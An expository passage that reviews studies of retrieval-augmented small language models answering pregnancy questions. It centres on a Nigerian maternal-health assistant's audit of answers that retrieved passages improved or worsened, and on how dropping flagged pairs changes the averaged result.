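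One pair of questions shows that the small model can use a relevant passage. Both describe the same woman in her second trimester. When the question used the words "severe nausea", the search found a section on treatment, and the model named several drugs and listed the tests she needed. When the question used "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the search returned a definition, a student exercise and a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one. The model also recommended an antiemetic without naming one. The treatment section was in the collection both times, so the search was at fault rather than the model.

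Separating the explanations would require measuring context utilization, the share of the passages' key facts that appear in the answer. A low share would mean that the model failed to use good text, and a high share would mean that the passages lacked the missing facts. An oracle condition, in which the model receives the best passages in the whole collection, would then show whether the collection contained those facts.

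The preprint includes a test with correct passages, but it measured only faithfulness and did not count omissions. The model contradicted its sources or went beyond them in 3.3% of answers. The preprint proposes training the small model to use retrieved text better and then repeating the comparison. A gain would support the first explanation, but a lack of improvement would be harder to interpret because the training might have been inadequate.

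A system could also try to avoid the harm by leaving out passages that match the question poorly. Filtering by cosine similarity did not work well, because good and bad passages had overlapping similarity scores. At a threshold of 0.55, only 35% of the passages kept were highly relevant (a relevance score of 5 or 6), and the filter discarded 37% of the highly relevant ones.

### Single answers from a Nigerian maternal-health assistant

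Okenla and colleagues examined how individual passages affected individual answers. They work for HelpMum Africa, which built an offline Android assistant for pregnant women, new mothers and community health workers in Nigeria. The assistant's collection consists of 21,673 question-and-answer records from earlier chatbots rather than guideline text. Reviewers checked the records against guidance from the WHO, Nigerian authorities and other bodies.

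A keyword search, with further checks on subject and stage of pregnancy, found acceptable passages for 74 of 150 test questions. Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller relative of the Zanzibar model, answered these 74 questions with and without the passages, and a language model judged each pair. With retrieval, 11 answers improved, 52 showed no important difference, and 11 were worse in at least one respect. Four of the worse answers suffered because unsuitable text entered the answer, but the judge could not trace the faults in the other seven to the passage.

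The table shows the four answers that unsuitable text made worse, followed by two of the seven with no clear cause.

| Subject of the question | Passage returned | Answer with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to keep for mother and baby | Nutrition in pregnancy and breastfeeding | Discussed diet instead of records |
| Headache with changes in vision | Weight gain in pregnancy | Added body-mass index and weight trends to the details for the referral |
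| Rapid weight gain, swelling and headache | Itching at night and reduced movement of the baby | Still advised urgent care, but added advice about itching |
| Why babies need routine vaccines | Vaccines and medicines during breastfeeding | Gave the main benefit, but added advice nobody had asked for |
| Convulsions | Diabetes | Did not mention diabetes |
| Itching at night | Advice to contact a health professional promptly | Suggested mentioning it at the next visit |

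The search probably made the first three errors because passages about pregnancy share many words, as the passages on stenting and surgery did in the Düsseldorf study.

In the convulsions case, the model correctly ignored the passage about diabetes, but its answer was rated lower in some respect than the one it gave without the passage. The settings should have made the model give the same reply to the same prompt every time, so the difference probably came from the passage or the instruction on how to use it, since the runs without retrieval had neither. Running the test with the instruction but no passage would show which.

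The itching case is more worrying than the four that Okenla and colleagues count as harmed by retrieval. Itching at night during pregnancy can be a sign of a liver disorder, and the passage correctly called for prompt contact, but the model weakened this advice in its answer. The audit does not count this as harm from retrieval because the passage was suitable, so its count misses cases in which the model failed to follow good text.

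Nobody used this assistant for real care during the study. The researchers ran the comparison on a simulated phone. They also timed nine requests on a real phone, but none of those used retrieval. Clinicians accepted 147 of 150 answers in a separate test, but they did not rate the 74 pairs.

The study also shows how dropping questions can reverse a result. Usefulness was rated from 0 to 4, and the average difference over all 74 pairs was −0.041, a total loss of three points. Okenla and colleagues also give the average without four pairs that they flagged after seeing the results. Those four accounted for a loss of five points, so the remaining 70 show a gain of two points, or +0.029 on average.

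Both averages are too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. The paper is also inconsistent about which four pairs it removed. The main text identifies them as the four that retrieval harmed, but an appendix includes two of them among the remaining 70. Okenla and colleagues treat the result for all 74 pairs as the main one and warn that the smaller set cannot show that retrieval helps.
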